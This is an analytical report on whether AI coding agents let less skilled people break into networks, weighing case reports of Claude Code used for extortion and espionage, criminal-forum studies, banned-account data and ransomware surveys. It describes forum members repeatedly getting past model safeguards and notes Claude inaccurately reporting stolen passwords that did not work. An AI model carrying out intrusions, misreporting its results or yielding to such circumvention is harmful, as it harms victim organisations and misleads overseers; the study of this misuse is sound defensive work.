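An operator who gives much of the work to AI may still have been able to do it without AI. Anthropic's August 2025 report, which also described the British ransomware seller, covers an extortionist who used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The agent searched for ways in, collected passwords and helped decide which data to steal. It also read victims' financial records to work out how much to demand. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

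Anthropic called the operator a sophisticated criminal. The operator had given the agent written instructions about preferred methods, and a beginner would not have had any. So the case mainly shows one capable person doing what had previously taken a team. It also shows an agent taking on some of the business side of extortion, which JadePuffer's agent botched less than a year later. The amounts are what the operator demanded, not what victims paid.

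The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is the clearest case of experts delegating work to AI. Anthropic attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and built a system around Claude Code to attack them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. The group broke into a small number of the targets.

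Even these operators had trouble with Claude's reports. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. A professional spy can check such claims, but a novice would struggle to.

The attacker Amazon described had much less skill and, according to Amazon, also delegated less to AI. The difference in delegation probably has more to do with the tools available than with the attackers. Building a system that let a model run attacks took expertise in 2025, but by the autumn of 2026 anyone could download one.

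### Switzerland's five cases

Government agencies began to report similar attacks in November 2026, so the evidence no longer came only from companies. Florian Schütz, the head of Switzerland's cybersecurity agency, said that attackers using AI agents had targeted five Swiss organisations and broken into four. Three of the five operated critical infrastructure, and the attackers broke into two of those three, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). The attacks caused no major disruptions.

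Schütz's figure of four out of five is not a success rate, because the victims came forward voluntarily and an organisation is more likely to notice and report a successful intrusion than a failed attempt. The Swiss NCSC, which shares its English name with Britain's NCSC, had originally heard only of successes. Two days before Schütz gave his figures, its *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* stated that the attackers had got in every time.

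The Swiss cases provide no evidence about skill because nobody knows who the attackers are. They could be beginners with a free framework, experienced criminals or spies. Schütz said an agent "cannot get into a system" without a flaw, and his agency wanted organisations to fix critical flaws within 24 hours (Constantin, 2026, *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*).

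Italy's national incident response team described a broader pattern in the same week. In the cases it had observed itself, agents broke into many systems within a few hours by combining known flaws, faulty settings and stolen passwords. This supports the claims about speed and scale but gives no further information about the people behind the agents.

### Which attacks become case reports

None of these cases quite shows that an agent can take a beginner through an intrusion, though one well-documented example, even an unusual one, would be enough. The attacker in Amazon's case could already use hacking tools, and JadePuffer's inexperience is inferred from mistakes that the agent may have made without the operator's knowledge.

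| Case | How investigators learned about the attack | Evidence of the operator's skill |
|---|---|---|
| Firewalls, early 2026 | The attacker left files on an open server | Low to medium, judging by the attacker's notes |
| JadePuffer, from June 2026 | Sysdig recorded the code that the agent ran | Disputed: serious mistakes in June, better tools in July |
| Northwave's case, published July 2026 | The agent's reports were on a machine the attacker had used | None |
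| 3AM, September 2026 | The attacker left traces on the schools' machines | Works as a ransomware affiliate and chose targets well |
| Extortion of 17 organisations, 2025 | Anthropic could see how the operator used Claude | Anthropic considered the operator sophisticated |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Anthropic could see how the operators used Claude | A state-sponsored group that built its own system |
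| Swiss attacks, November 2026 | Victims came forward | None |

The published cases can badly mislead readers about how common such operators are, because careless attackers are the easiest to study. Suppose 100 people use agents to break into companies, of whom 80 are careful experts and 20 are careless beginners. If investigators can reconstruct 5 percent of the experts' attacks and half of the beginners', they will publish 14 cases, ten of them involving beginners. A reader would think that beginners made up 71 percent of the attackers, when they made up only 20 percent.

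A similar selection effect probably shaped the cases that reveal the most about the operator. Amazon could assess the attacker it studied so precisely because that person stored everything on an open server. JadePuffer returned to a server whose activity Sysdig had already described publicly. An operator who noticed the planted text, or who read the report before returning, might never have been documented.

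The same carelessness makes the AI easier to recognise. Investigators look for chatty comments in code, numbered versions and rapid retries. But someone who understands the code can delete the comments, and an agent that succeeds at the first attempt leaves no retries to find, so careful use of AI may look like an ordinary attack.

An attacker who leaves files on an open server may still be technically skilled. The security company TrendAI examined three attackers' servers that had been open to outsiders, all connected with attacks on organisations in Japan. According to The Hacker News, one belonged to an experienced operator who had run at least six campaigns between January and October 2026 and used AI only to develop tools and scripts. On another, a platform with 44 agents had run checks on at least 19 organisations and written a report on each in the same format.

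Case reports also tend to leave out failed attempts. If a beginner starts an agent and it never gets past the victim's firewall, there is usually nothing for an investigator to examine. Case reports are therefore weak evidence of how often beginners succeed, even if they include too many beginners. AI companies see some failed attempts on their own services, but they can't see attempts by someone running an open-weight model on a private computer.

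The companies that publish these reports also gain from striking cases. Sysdig, Bitdefender and Northwave sell protection or help after an attack, and the first attack of its kind attracts more attention than another one that used a stolen password. Sysdig called its case the "first documented case of agentic ransomware", and Clark told CyberScoop that the model had driven the attack from end to end, although he also listed what a person had done. Expel also sells security services, but its pitch was that customers should keep calm and attend to the basics.

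Commercial interest seems to have affected the reports' headlines more than their evidence. Sysdig gave both explanations for the bitcoin address, including the one that made its case less remarkable. Bitdefender volunteered that the hybrid attack it reported might have involved only a person pasting text into a chatbot. The reports are more reliable about the code than about what kind of person was responsible, because the companies could examine the code but had to guess about the operator.

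## Is the attacker population changing? Forums, banned accounts and incident counts

A case report can show that somebody used an agent to break into a company, but showing whether more people are attempting intrusions, or whether they are less skilled than before, takes data on many people, including those who fail. Two studies come closest to providing such data. Hughes and colleagues' forum research found that AI did little for beginners, while Guru and colleagues' study of banned Anthropic accounts found less skilled people using AI for increasingly serious work. Security companies have also published more dramatic figures, including a claim that AI played a part in 84 percent of ransomware attacks.

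### How the researchers read the forums

Hughes and colleagues used CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from over 15 years of criminal forums and chat channels. They searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding". When a post matched, they kept the whole thread, because a reply often makes little sense alone. They discarded threads that began before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. This left 97,895 threads, the latest from December 2025.

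The researchers could not read all of these closely, so they combined three samples. They drew 300 threads at random, spread across forums and dates, and another 300 spread across topics that a program had identified. They then added 2,603 threads about coding or hacking with AI, which an AI model had picked out. Two researchers read and categorised the combined sample, and one of them went through more than 20,000 further discussions.

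The researchers ignored one figure that looks like a direct count of beginners who got real help from AI. An AI model had labelled 106 threads, roughly one in 900, as accounts of AI helping somebody overcome a barrier, but when the researchers read the threads, they found that the model had mislabelled almost all of them.

The model was better at finding relevant threads, and about 80 percent of those it picked concerned AI and coding. But the researchers warn that these threads alone would have been "wholly misleading", because long discussions of AI coding dominated them. The random samples included other uses of AI that were far more common on the forums.

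### Beginners before 2026

Most talk about chatbots made for crime came from people who wanted free access or were speculating about the future of hacking. Those who had tried the chatbots often complained that the code they produced did not work without an expert's guidance. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had learned to hack or built working tools with these chatbots.

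Members were happier with mainstream models, but most of their success stories came from lawful work in their day jobs or hobbies. One had spent an hour trying ten scripts for downloading email before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. The researchers found no credible account of a member using AI to discover a new flaw or to make malware meaningfully better. When one member posted AI-assisted instructions for disguising malware, a more experienced member replied that attackers like this would be very easy for a security analyst to deal with.

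Where AI was changing a criminal business, as it was for spam websites and romance scams, forum members discussed it at length and swapped methods. The lack of similar discussion about intrusion is therefore some evidence that AI was changing little there. The researchers accept that people who succeed at breaking into companies have good reason to keep quiet, but point out that sellers and show-offs have reason to talk.

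A lack of discussion on the forums doesn't necessarily mean that a method has failed. Discussion of AI-written articles peaked soon after ChatGPT's release and then declined steadily. The researchers think this may be because the methods worked, so members no longer needed to discuss them. But members had first gone through a period of actively sharing early results about article writing, and the researchers saw no such period for intrusion.

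Dupont, Whelan and Paquette reached a similar conclusion about criminal chatbots in a smaller study, which Hughes and colleagues cite. In 160 threads collected by security companies, forum members were mostly trying to use mainstream AI tools or get past their restrictions, and very few had succeeded with products made for crime.

### Coding agents reach the forums

In January 2026, forum members began using Claude for coding in large numbers, around the same time as ordinary software companies. Hughes and colleagues extended their data to July to cover the change. Their search now found 175,290 threads since November 2022, so about 77,000 had been added in seven months, compared with 98,000 in the previous three years. They do not discuss this jump. It might reflect a surge of interest in AI, additions to the archive, or the AI-written filler that some members were posting to build a reputation.

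Beginners still complained that they could not get useful results, and the researchers concluded that AI coding helped only people who already had skills. Complaints about AI-written projects too tangled to maintain were now much more common. Members who discussed their finances sometimes mentioned doing low-paid manual work alongside fraud. For most of them, AI seems to have become necessary to keep up with competitors rather than a source of new wealth.

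The evidence for 2026 is weaker than for earlier years. The AI model had picked 548 of the 575 threads the researchers read. Only 27 came solely from the other samples, which had previously corrected the model's bias towards discussions of AI coding. Claude may therefore appear to have been more widely used than it was.

The same bias could affect the findings about beginners, although the direction is less clear. Beginners may have less reason to post when their agent succeeds than when it fails, especially if it succeeded in breaking into somebody's network.

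The 2026 threads also contain little about delegating an intrusion to an agent. Members who discussed agents mostly used them for dull administrative work and running fake accounts. That is a reason to doubt that agents had transformed intrusion by July, but it also means the study has few examples of beginners trying the kind of delegation that RAND tested.

### Safeguards as friction

By late 2024, forum members were struggling to get past the restrictions on mainstream models. A successful method usually stopped working within a week, sometimes within days. Some members turned to models they could run themselves, but these were weaker and slower and needed expensive hardware. In 2026, members were still preoccupied with getting around restrictions, and their methods had become more elaborate.

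Hughes and colleagues, who had not set out to praise AI companies, present this finding as a surprise. They argue that a safeguard people regularly defeat can still be useful, because it adds enough cost and trouble to stop them from building a lasting business on the model. They also cite sellers who charged about a dollar for each fake nude image, which few people would have paid if anyone could easily make one.

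The argument is more convincing for services than for individual intruders. Someone who sells access to an unrestricted model will lose customers if it doesn't work every week, while a person who wants to break into one company may need it for only an afternoon. Short-lived methods could therefore hold back the market but do much less to stop a determined beginner who can find one that still works.

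### The people who never post

The study covers forums anyone can join, so it misses closed groups and people who communicate only in private. Some of the trade may also have moved to Telegram, Discord or YouTube. Hughes and colleagues argue that the forums are still large, active markets, and that useful new methods would probably have spread to them from elsewhere.

If agents bring new people into intrusion, forums may be less useful for finding them than for finding earlier beginners. Zeus buyers posted because they needed help with troubleshooting, and a beginner whose agent does the troubleshooting doesn't need to ask.

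The researchers argue, however, that newcomers join forums for company as well as advice. Members objected when administrators introduced chatbots, and one said he came "for human interaction". But these members had stayed while traffic fell and the membership aged. People who did not want company may have already left or never joined.

Hughes and colleagues also suggest that AI could enlarge the attacker population without making intrusion easier. If AI puts software developers out of work, some may turn to fraud or hacking, and the average skill of attackers might then go up. So far this is only a worry, but forum members' anxiety about losing programming work increased sharply from mid-2025.

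### What 832 banned users asked for

Anthropic can see what its users ask for, even if they would not admit it on a forum. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated systems and investigators flagged them for malicious cyber activity. The researchers selected them from a larger number of banned accounts, choosing those with enough detail to match each user's activity against MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. They recorded 13,873 matches.

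Most of these people wanted help with preparation. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, 560 of the 832 used AI to write malware. Only 54, or 6.5 percent, used it to move from one machine to another inside a network.

More than 54 people may have moved through networks, since some of the others may have done so without AI's help. Anthropic may have banned some before they had the chance, and many probably never got into a network at all.

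About 80 percent of the users had worked with Claude Code, the agent that RAND tested. Few used AI to move through a network, so most of those who had worked with the agent seem to have used it for programming rather than for intrusion. A count of people who use agents would therefore greatly overstate how many delegate intrusions to them.

The least skilled users drew on about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled on about 20. Anthropic says the gap is small because AI can now do highly technical work for a person. Guru and colleagues add that five years ago, using 16 techniques might have suggested a mature, well-funded operation.

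This would be good evidence of a lower skill floor if we knew the techniques had worked. But the study records only what people used the model for, and a beginner who asked about 16 techniques may have failed at all of them. The selection of accounts probably narrowed the gap too, because a beginner who asked two clumsy questions and gave up would not have left enough detail to be included. The beginners in the study are therefore likely to be unusually persistent. There is also no comparable group from before AI, when beginners with ready-made tools may have tried many techniques too.

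### Adding up risk

Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding together ratings of the person's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm the person wanted, and the actual or potential impact.

Security analysts more often multiply such factors, because an attack needs all of them to succeed. An attacker with skill and a target but no flaw to exploit will fail, and multiplication correctly gives a score of zero. Anthropic wanted a score that defenders could use to decide which cases deserve attention, including cases where one factor is missing or unknown.

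One of its examples is an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces an attack program that can spread by itself. Suppose this person gets 0 out of 100 for threat profile, 90 for the model's contribution and 60 for potential impact. Multiplying the three gives zero, so the case disappears. Averaging them gives 50, so somebody looks into it. (The numbers and the equal weights are invented.)

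However, a person can get a high score without attacking anyone. Somebody who writes working malware but never uses it still gets points for the model's contribution and for what the malware could do. Guru and colleagues say that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

The score is somewhat related to what people do inside networks. The 54 users who moved between machines with AI's help averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The score is only weakly related to skill. Technical skill counts towards the score, so the researchers removed that component before comparing the two, and found a correlation of 0.28. Differences in skill therefore account for about 8 percent of the variation in the rest of the score.

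Guru and colleagues conclude that a person's skill is a poor guide to how much a model can help them. This is consistent with AI lowering the skill needed for intrusion, but the score measures how worrying the help was, and a beginner may be unable to use that help.

### From 33 to 56 percent

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months of the study to 56 percent in the second. Chance is unlikely to explain this 23-point rise, because the margin of error on the difference would be about seven points if the accounts were divided about evenly between the two periods.

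Users' behaviour changed less than the ratings did. The median user drew on 16 techniques in both periods, and the most common techniques stayed much the same. Use of AI to look for accounts inside a victim's systems rose by 8.9 percent, while use for phishing fell by 8.6 percent. These changes fit a gradual move towards work inside networks, but they seem too small to explain the large rise in the ratings on their own.

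The increase from 33 to 56 percent in the share of accounts above the line between low and medium risk may partly reflect where that line falls. If scores followed a bell curve, with two-thirds of accounts within ten points of the average, a rise of about six points in the average would be enough to produce that increase. Anthropic also released stronger models during the year, so a user who made the same request in both periods could have received more capable help in the second, and therefore a higher score, without becoming more ambitious.

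Better detection could also have produced much of the rise, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose there were 2,000 malicious accounts in each period, of which 400 were medium risk or higher. In the first period the company catches 100 of those 400 and 200 of the rest, so a third of its cases are medium risk or higher. It then builds better detectors for serious misuse and, in the second period, catches 250 of the 400 and again 200 of the rest. The share rises to 56 percent, although the users have not changed.

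The researchers doubt that better detection explains the whole rise, because they saw more people asking for help inside networks, including people of low and middling skill. But better detectors would also find more of those people. Anthropic could test this by running its current detectors over its earlier records, if it still has them, and checking how much of the rise remains.

Even if the whole rise is real, it measures a change in how people used Claude, not in how many people became intruders. The study does not establish whether its less skilled users were new to intrusion.

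### Why forums and accounts disagree

Both studies found that people mostly used AI to write code, and that few used it for work inside a victim's network. They disagree about whether AI helps less skilled people at all.

| | Forum study | Account study |
|---|---|---|
| Who could be included | Anyone who posted about AI on an open forum | People Anthropic caught misusing Claude and knew enough about |
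| Period | November 2022 to December 2025, with a smaller update to July 2026 | March 2025 to March 2026 |
| What the researchers observed | What people chose to write about AI | What people asked AI to do |
| Who is missing | Closed groups, and people who succeed quietly | People who used other models or no AI, and anyone Anthropic did not catch |
| What would count as a sign of change | Beginners reporting success, or a market in AI tools and guides | More dangerous requests, whether or not they worked |

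The same case could support both conclusions. A beginner might ask Claude to find the administrator accounts on a victim's network, get a plausible program, fail to make it work, and complain on a forum. Anthropic would record a low-skilled user attempting an advanced technique, while Hughes and colleagues would record a beginner who got nothing useful from AI.

The people in the two studies probably also had different goals. Many forum members had little reason to break into a network, while Anthropic's sample includes only people it had banned for malicious cyber activity. AI could have made a large difference to the banned users even if the average forum member noticed none.

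Timing also explains part of the disagreement. The main forum sample ends in December 2025, just before members started using Claude in large numbers, while Anthropic's second period runs until March 2026 and includes the start of that change. Timing doesn't explain all of it, because beginners were still complaining in the forum update, which covers the first half of 2026.

Neither study has a total for the population its cases came from. To show that attackers had become less skilled overall, researchers would need to know what share of all attackers were beginners at two different dates. The forum researchers counted threads and Anthropic counted accounts, but one person can start dozens of threads or open several accounts after a ban. An increase in low-skilled Claude users could mean that there are more low-skilled attackers or just that more attackers are using Claude.

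The 2026 edition of Verizon's yearly study of data breaches is not fully independent of Anthropic's report, because it includes some of Anthropic's results from the 832 accounts. If the two reports agree about how attackers use AI, the reason may be that both describe the same accounts.

### "AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks"

On 14 October 2026, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* gave a much simpler account. The figure comes from Semperis (2026), a security company that helps organisations protect and recover the systems that control who can log in. Its website states that 84 percent of attacks "weaponized AI in some way".

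That number comes from a Semperis survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals whose organisations had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees' homes and families*). Nobody examined the attacks themselves to produce it. The opening sentence of the CBS News article is more precise than its headline and refers to 84 percent of surveyed victims.

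The share of victims reporting AI can be much higher than the share of attacks involving it, because 69 percent of the organisations had been hit more than once in a year. If 100 victims suffered three attacks each, and 84 of them reported AI in just one of the three, then 84 percent of victims would have reported AI but only 28 percent of attacks would have involved it.

"Linked" also covers both attacks that used AI and attacks on a victim's AI. In Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report*, 40 percent of respondents said they had been victims of an AI-based attack, and 44 percent said attackers had exploited the respondents' own AI agents or systems. The two figures add up to 84, which may be how the company reached its total. If so, more than half of the "linked" cases involved a victim's AI, and because the attacker may not have used any, those cases are not evidence of whether agents help beginners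 attack.

Even the 40 percent figure measures what victims believed. An employee who restores servers after an attack cannot see the attacker's screen. In the 3AM case, professional investigators could not be certain whether an agent had run the commands. A well-written phishing email may persuade a victim, perhaps correctly, that AI was involved, but people could already write such emails before 2022.

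The investigators' experience also fits poorly with the survey. Three weeks after Semperis published its report, Baciu called the 3AM attack "the first case of this kind we have investigated". He meant an attack carried out jointly by a person and an AI model, which is much narrower than AI use "in some way". But if AI had been doing much of the work in most ransomware attacks, a company that investigates them would probably have seen such a case sooner.

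Other answers in the survey suggest that its respondents are not typical victims. Semperis reports that 59 percent of the organisations had paid a ransom, about twice the share that Chainalysis estimated for 2025. It also reports that 19 percent said the attackers had physically intruded, a surprisingly high share for a crime that can be committed remotely. The survey may have reached organisations with unusually bad experiences, or respondents may have interpreted the questions broadly.

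A 2025 working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management had already given a similar figure, attributing about 80 percent of ransomware attacks to AI. MIT withdrew it after security researchers objected that it had labelled criminal groups as users of AI without evidence. Semperis' figure comes from victims' answers, but both figures count any connection with AI and are then cited as if AI had carried out the attacks.

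### Other counts of AI attacks

Three months before the Semperis report, the email security company Proofpoint published a survey with a similar headline, which Palmer (2026) covered in July in *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*. Proofpoint surveyed 953 people, according to CISO Community's *AI-Powered Ransomware Makes Attackers More Successful, Survey* (2026), and 65 percent of those whose organisations had been hit by ransomware said AI had made the attack more effective.

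Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026) describes these victims as having "confirmed" that AI made the attacks more effective, but this is their opinion. To know it, a victim would have to know how the same attack would have gone without AI. RAND needed a randomised trial to estimate AI's effect on a set of practice tasks, and most of its results were still uncertain.

Proofpoint's chief strategy officer, Ryan Kalember, makes a more modest claim than the headline. He says in an article by Greenberg for the technology site DIGIT that AI "hasn't fundamentally changed ransomware" but has improved the attacks that lead to it, such as phishing. That is plausible, and better phishing could help beginners get a first password, though it would not help them with the work that follows.

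Another headline figure comes from counting attacks rather than surveying victims. *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026) reports the security company's warning in February 2026 that AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled in a year. Such a count rises when attackers use AI more, but also when analysts get better at recognising it. Established criminals adopting the same tools as everyone else would also explain a doubling in AI use. Once most programmers use AI, nearly every attack will be "AI-enabled", and we will learn almost nothing about the attacker from that label.

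### New groups and first-time offenders

Counts of ransomware groups are slightly more relevant to who is attacking, since they count attackers. The security company S-RM dealt with 67 different groups in its 2025 cases, up from 58 the year before, according to DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026). Quinn, also writing for DIGIT, reports that another company, BlackFog, tracked 130 groups in 2025, 52 of them new.

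New groups made up 40 percent of BlackFog's total but carried out only 17 percent of the attacks that victims had not made public. The most active newcomers together claimed just over 300 victims, while one established group, Qilin, claimed 1,115. If the new groups were made up of beginners, they were not yet causing most of the damage.

But a new group may be experienced criminals under a new name. Both counts also cover 2025, before coding agents became common on the forums, so agents probably don't explain much of the growth.

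A count of first-time offenders would be much more useful. Police and court records name people and can show whether they have previous convictions, which the surveys, group counts and forum samples can't. If agents were drawing newcomers into intrusion, first-time arrests for it should eventually rise.

Investigations are slow. LockBit was recruiting affiliates by January 2020, but British police published their count of 194 affiliates only after taking over its systems in 2024. Forum members took up coding agents in large numbers in January 2026. Many people who first tried an intrusion with an agent that year would not appear in court records until 2027 or later, if police caught them at all.

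A rise in first-time arrests would still need careful interpretation. Arrests, like case reports, probably over-represent careless people, and better policing would also raise the number. A person with no convictions may also have ten years of experience and simply not have been caught before.

Arrest records would be far more informative if police noted what each suspect had done before. In the invented forum, a card seller who breaks into a company with an agent is already a criminal but is new to intrusion. A teenager who does the same is new to both crime and intrusion. An experienced affiliate who switches to an agent has only changed tools. Police often seize a suspect's computer and messages, and these could show the suspect's history and whether the agent carried out the intrusion or only gave advice.

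## Obstacles that remain when breaking in gets easier

A beginner who uses an agent to break into a company's network still has to avoid the company's security team, persuade the victim to pay, turn the ransom into spendable money and stay out of prison. An agent can take over some of this work. The rest depends on decisions by victims, banks, business partners and police, which technical ability does little to change.

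*Silicon den*, by Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, compares cybercriminals to entrepreneurs. The researchers explain on Light Blue Touchpaper that, unlike an ordinary start-up, a malware gang can't raise venture capital, so its profits have to pay for new products as well as wages. AI agents make a first attempt at intrusion easier, but a beginner who never collects a ransom has no profits with which to buy stolen passwords or pay a launderer.

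### More stolen passwords than anyone could use

By 2011 criminals were stealing bank passwords in large numbers. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, cite one botnet that collected 8,310 in ten days, a rate of about 303,000 a year. They argue that few of these passwords produced any money, because emptying an account is hard.

Their argument starts from American law, which requires banks to refund all but the first $50 of a fraudulent transfer. Most banks refund everything. If a password were enough to send money irreversibly and without a trace, a dishonest customer could send it to herself, report a theft and collect a refund. Banks can't allow that, so they have to be able to reverse any transfer that needs only a password.

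Thieves therefore needed money mules, people who receive stolen money in their own accounts and send it on by a method that banks cannot reverse. In Florêncio and Herley's example, a thief moves $9,000 from a victim to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 to the thief. When the bank reverses the first transfer, the victim gets the money back and the mule loses $8,100.

Most money mules handled only one transfer, so using the passwords from that single botnet would have required about a third of a million mules a year. Florêncio and Herley cite Cisco's estimate that there could be 10,000 stolen passwords for every one the available mules could handle. At that ratio, a tool that doubled the number of stolen passwords would have earned thieves almost nothing extra.

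According to *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (jabenninghoff, 2012), the journalist Brian Krebs objected that the main victims were small and medium-sized businesses, which do not get the same refunds. This changes who bore the losses, but thieves still had to get the money out before a bank reversed the transfer. In five cases that Florêncio and Herley take from Krebs's reporting, thieves took about $5 million, and banks blocked or recovered about $4 million of it.

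The average price of access to a company network also fell, from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to Darkweb IQ figures in The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Known payments to access brokers came to about $14 million in 2025, less than 2 percent of known ransoms. Many attackers break in without paying a broker, but most of the money still seems to go to people who can turn access into a ransom.

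Darkweb IQ attributes the low price to an oversupply of cheap but "operationally constrained" access, which limits what buyers can do with it. Agents could make access that nobody wanted worth buying if they can get from a poor starting point to valuable systems.

### Defended targets

Most tests of agents have used networks that nobody was defending, so how much an agent helps a beginner against an active security team is largely unknown. Real intrusions give defenders chances to notice the attacker. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026, attackers moved between machines in 76 percent of the cases the company handled and explored the network in 52 percent. Fewer cases reached encryption or disruption.

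Defenders can also use agents to test their own networks. Unlike intruders, who have to stay hidden, they can work openly, with full access and as often as they like. ThreatBook's tool was meant for such testing before attackers took it up. In July 2026 Axios described both defenders and criminals as increasingly comfortable experimenting with AI. But an organisation that already leaves known flaws open for months may gain little from finding more.

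AI can also make attacks harder to recognise. Hughes and colleagues point out that much defensive work consists of spotting repetition, such as the same phishing message sent to thousands of people. But a model can write each message differently. Nobody has yet measured whether this outweighs what defenders gain from AI.

Attackers can avoid some technical defenses by deceiving people. Deception was the most common way attackers got in among Coveware's cases that quarter, while the use of software flaws declined. The Silent Ransom Group, known for telephoning law firms, has also sent people posing as IT staff into the firms' offices to steal files from the computers. An agent could help prepare the cover story, but a person still has to make the visit.

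### Keeping servers and accounts running

Criminal services depend on a lot of dull work. Collier and colleagues describe people who search for hosting companies that won't ban them, move everything when a host bans them, and replace infected computers as a botnet shrinks. Forum moderators screen posts and handle complaints, often for about $20 a month. Collier and colleagues found that boredom led to burnout, and that services closed when the people maintaining them gave up.

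Agents are better suited to tedious work than to most of the other obstacles. An agent can rebuild a server from a saved configuration or answer the same customer question a hundred times without getting bored. Forum members were already using agents for administrative work in early 2026. But Hughes and colleagues warn that automation that is easy to start can become complicated to manage at scale, especially when technology companies are trying to shut it down. An agent also can't stop a hosting company from closing an account.

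Saving work on server maintenance matters more to suppliers of criminal services than to beginners. The largest booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, must keep dozens of servers running every day, while someone attacking one company may need only a few for a week. If agents make criminal services easier to run, beginners could still benefit indirectly, because the services could become cheaper and more reliable.

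### Getting the victim to pay

An agent can negotiate at any hour, including when human criminals would be unavailable. In a case Coveware handled in January 2020, the extortionists disappeared for several weeks and then said that a virus had sickened their whole team. Coveware took this for a poor excuse, but now thinks they may well have been working near the origin of the Covid-19 pandemic and caught an early version of the virus.

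Axios lists negotiating with the victim among the tasks that JadePuffer's agent automated, but negotiation could not have replaced the lost encryption key.

Victims are also refusing to pay, for reasons that have little to do with negotiating skill. According to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows*, 23 percent of victims in Coveware's cases paid in the third quarter of 2025, and 19 percent paid when the attacker had only stolen data. By the second quarter of 2026, the overall rate had reached a new low, and the rate for data theft alone was 15 percent.

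A victim of data theft who pays the criminal to delete the files can't check that they were deleted. In June 2026 the group Icarus stole customer records from the software company Klue. Somebody reportedly paid to have the records deleted, but a different criminal group turned out to have kept samples of the data and the names of the victims.

Victims refuse to pay less often when attackers have encrypted their data. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found that 48 percent of victims with encrypted data paid, close to the average of the past four years. Attackers encrypted data in 56 percent of the attacks Sophos covered, so if nobody else paid, about 27 percent of all victims did, which is close to Chainalysis' estimate of 29 percent for 2025.

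Technical help from an agent can somewhat improve an attacker's odds of being paid a ransom. In the cases Sophos studied where data was encrypted, 66 percent of victims recovered from backups, up 12 percentage points in a year, and an agent that reaches the backups first could remove that option. It could also help a beginner choose targets more likely to pay, since 72 percent of local and state governments in the same group paid, compared with 32 percent of retailers.

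### Turning a ransom into money

Ransomware avoids the problem that made money mules scarce, because the victim sends cryptocurrency and no bank can reverse the payment. The criminal still has to find someone who will exchange the cryptocurrency for ordinary money without asking where it came from.

Money laundering services are expanding. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports Chainalysis's estimate that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of it through nearly 1,800 active wallets, up from a handful a few years earlier. Known ransoms, at about $820 million, were roughly 1 percent of the $82 billion. Ransom payments could grow several times over before straining a system of that size, although some launderers may avoid ransom money because it attracts police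 attention.

An agent can move cryptocurrency between wallets but can't supply a person or company that will exchange it for dollars. A beginner has to find one, pay the commission and trust them to hand over the rest.

This limit was much tighter in the spam trade of the early 2010s. Sellers of counterfeit watches and unlicensed medicines needed a bank that would accept card payments for them. When researchers placed test orders, the 76 payments they could trace went through only 13 banks, and three banks handled payments for more than 95 percent of the goods advertised in the spam they had collected. An agent would have sped up steps that were already quick, such as renting a new server on demand or buying a web address for less than a dollar, but arranging a new bank took days or weeks.

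### Partners and police

Lusthaus (2025) describes a trade that includes coders, managers, street criminals and people who protect them, many of them organised into groups that resemble firms. His examples include DarkSide and REvil, the groups behind the 2021 attacks on the fuel company Colonial Pipeline and the software company Kaseya. This organisation helps criminals deal with the risk of being cheated by partners they cannot sue. Florêncio and Herley describe the same problem in anonymous markets, where every seller has an incentive to lie.

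Criminal forums partly make up for the lack of trust between buyers and sellers with reputation scores and escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the buyer receives the goods. Newcomers have no reputation, and an AI agent can't vouch for them.

An agent can reduce the number of partners an attacker has to trust and pay, for example by doing the work of a hired programmer. Lone attackers were the largest category in Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026, at 17 percent, ahead of any named group. Coveware doesn't say how many of them used AI, and the category would also include experienced affiliates who had left a gang.

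Criminals with fewer partners also have fewer people who might talk to the police. But if they use a commercial model, the company that runs it may keep a record of every request. Hughes and colleagues note that police could use chatbots to watch what criminals do. Axios reports that many early AI-assisted attacks involved basic mistakes, such as exposed servers and instructions to the model left inside the malware. An expert would know to look for these, but a beginner might not realise that the agent had left anything behind.

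### Rare success, but thirteen times as much of it

The size of the remaining obstacles is a weaker guide to the number of successful attacks than one might expect. In a hypothetical attack, four technical steps each have a 50 percent chance of working, and the attacker then has a 10 percent chance of getting the ransom and being able to spend it. Such an attack pays about 0.6 percent of the time, or once in 160 attempts.

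Now suppose an agent raises the chance of success at each technical step to 95 percent but doesn't make cashing out any easier. The chance of being paid rises to 8.1 percent. More than nine in ten attempts still earn nothing, but thirteen times as many earn money as before.

At the start, the four technical steps together held back more attacks than cashing out did, even though cashing out was the single step least likely to work. It had a 10 percent chance of working, compared with 50 percent for each technical step, but the chance that all four technical steps would work was only 6 percent. Even a perfect way of cashing out would have raised the number of paying attacks only tenfold.

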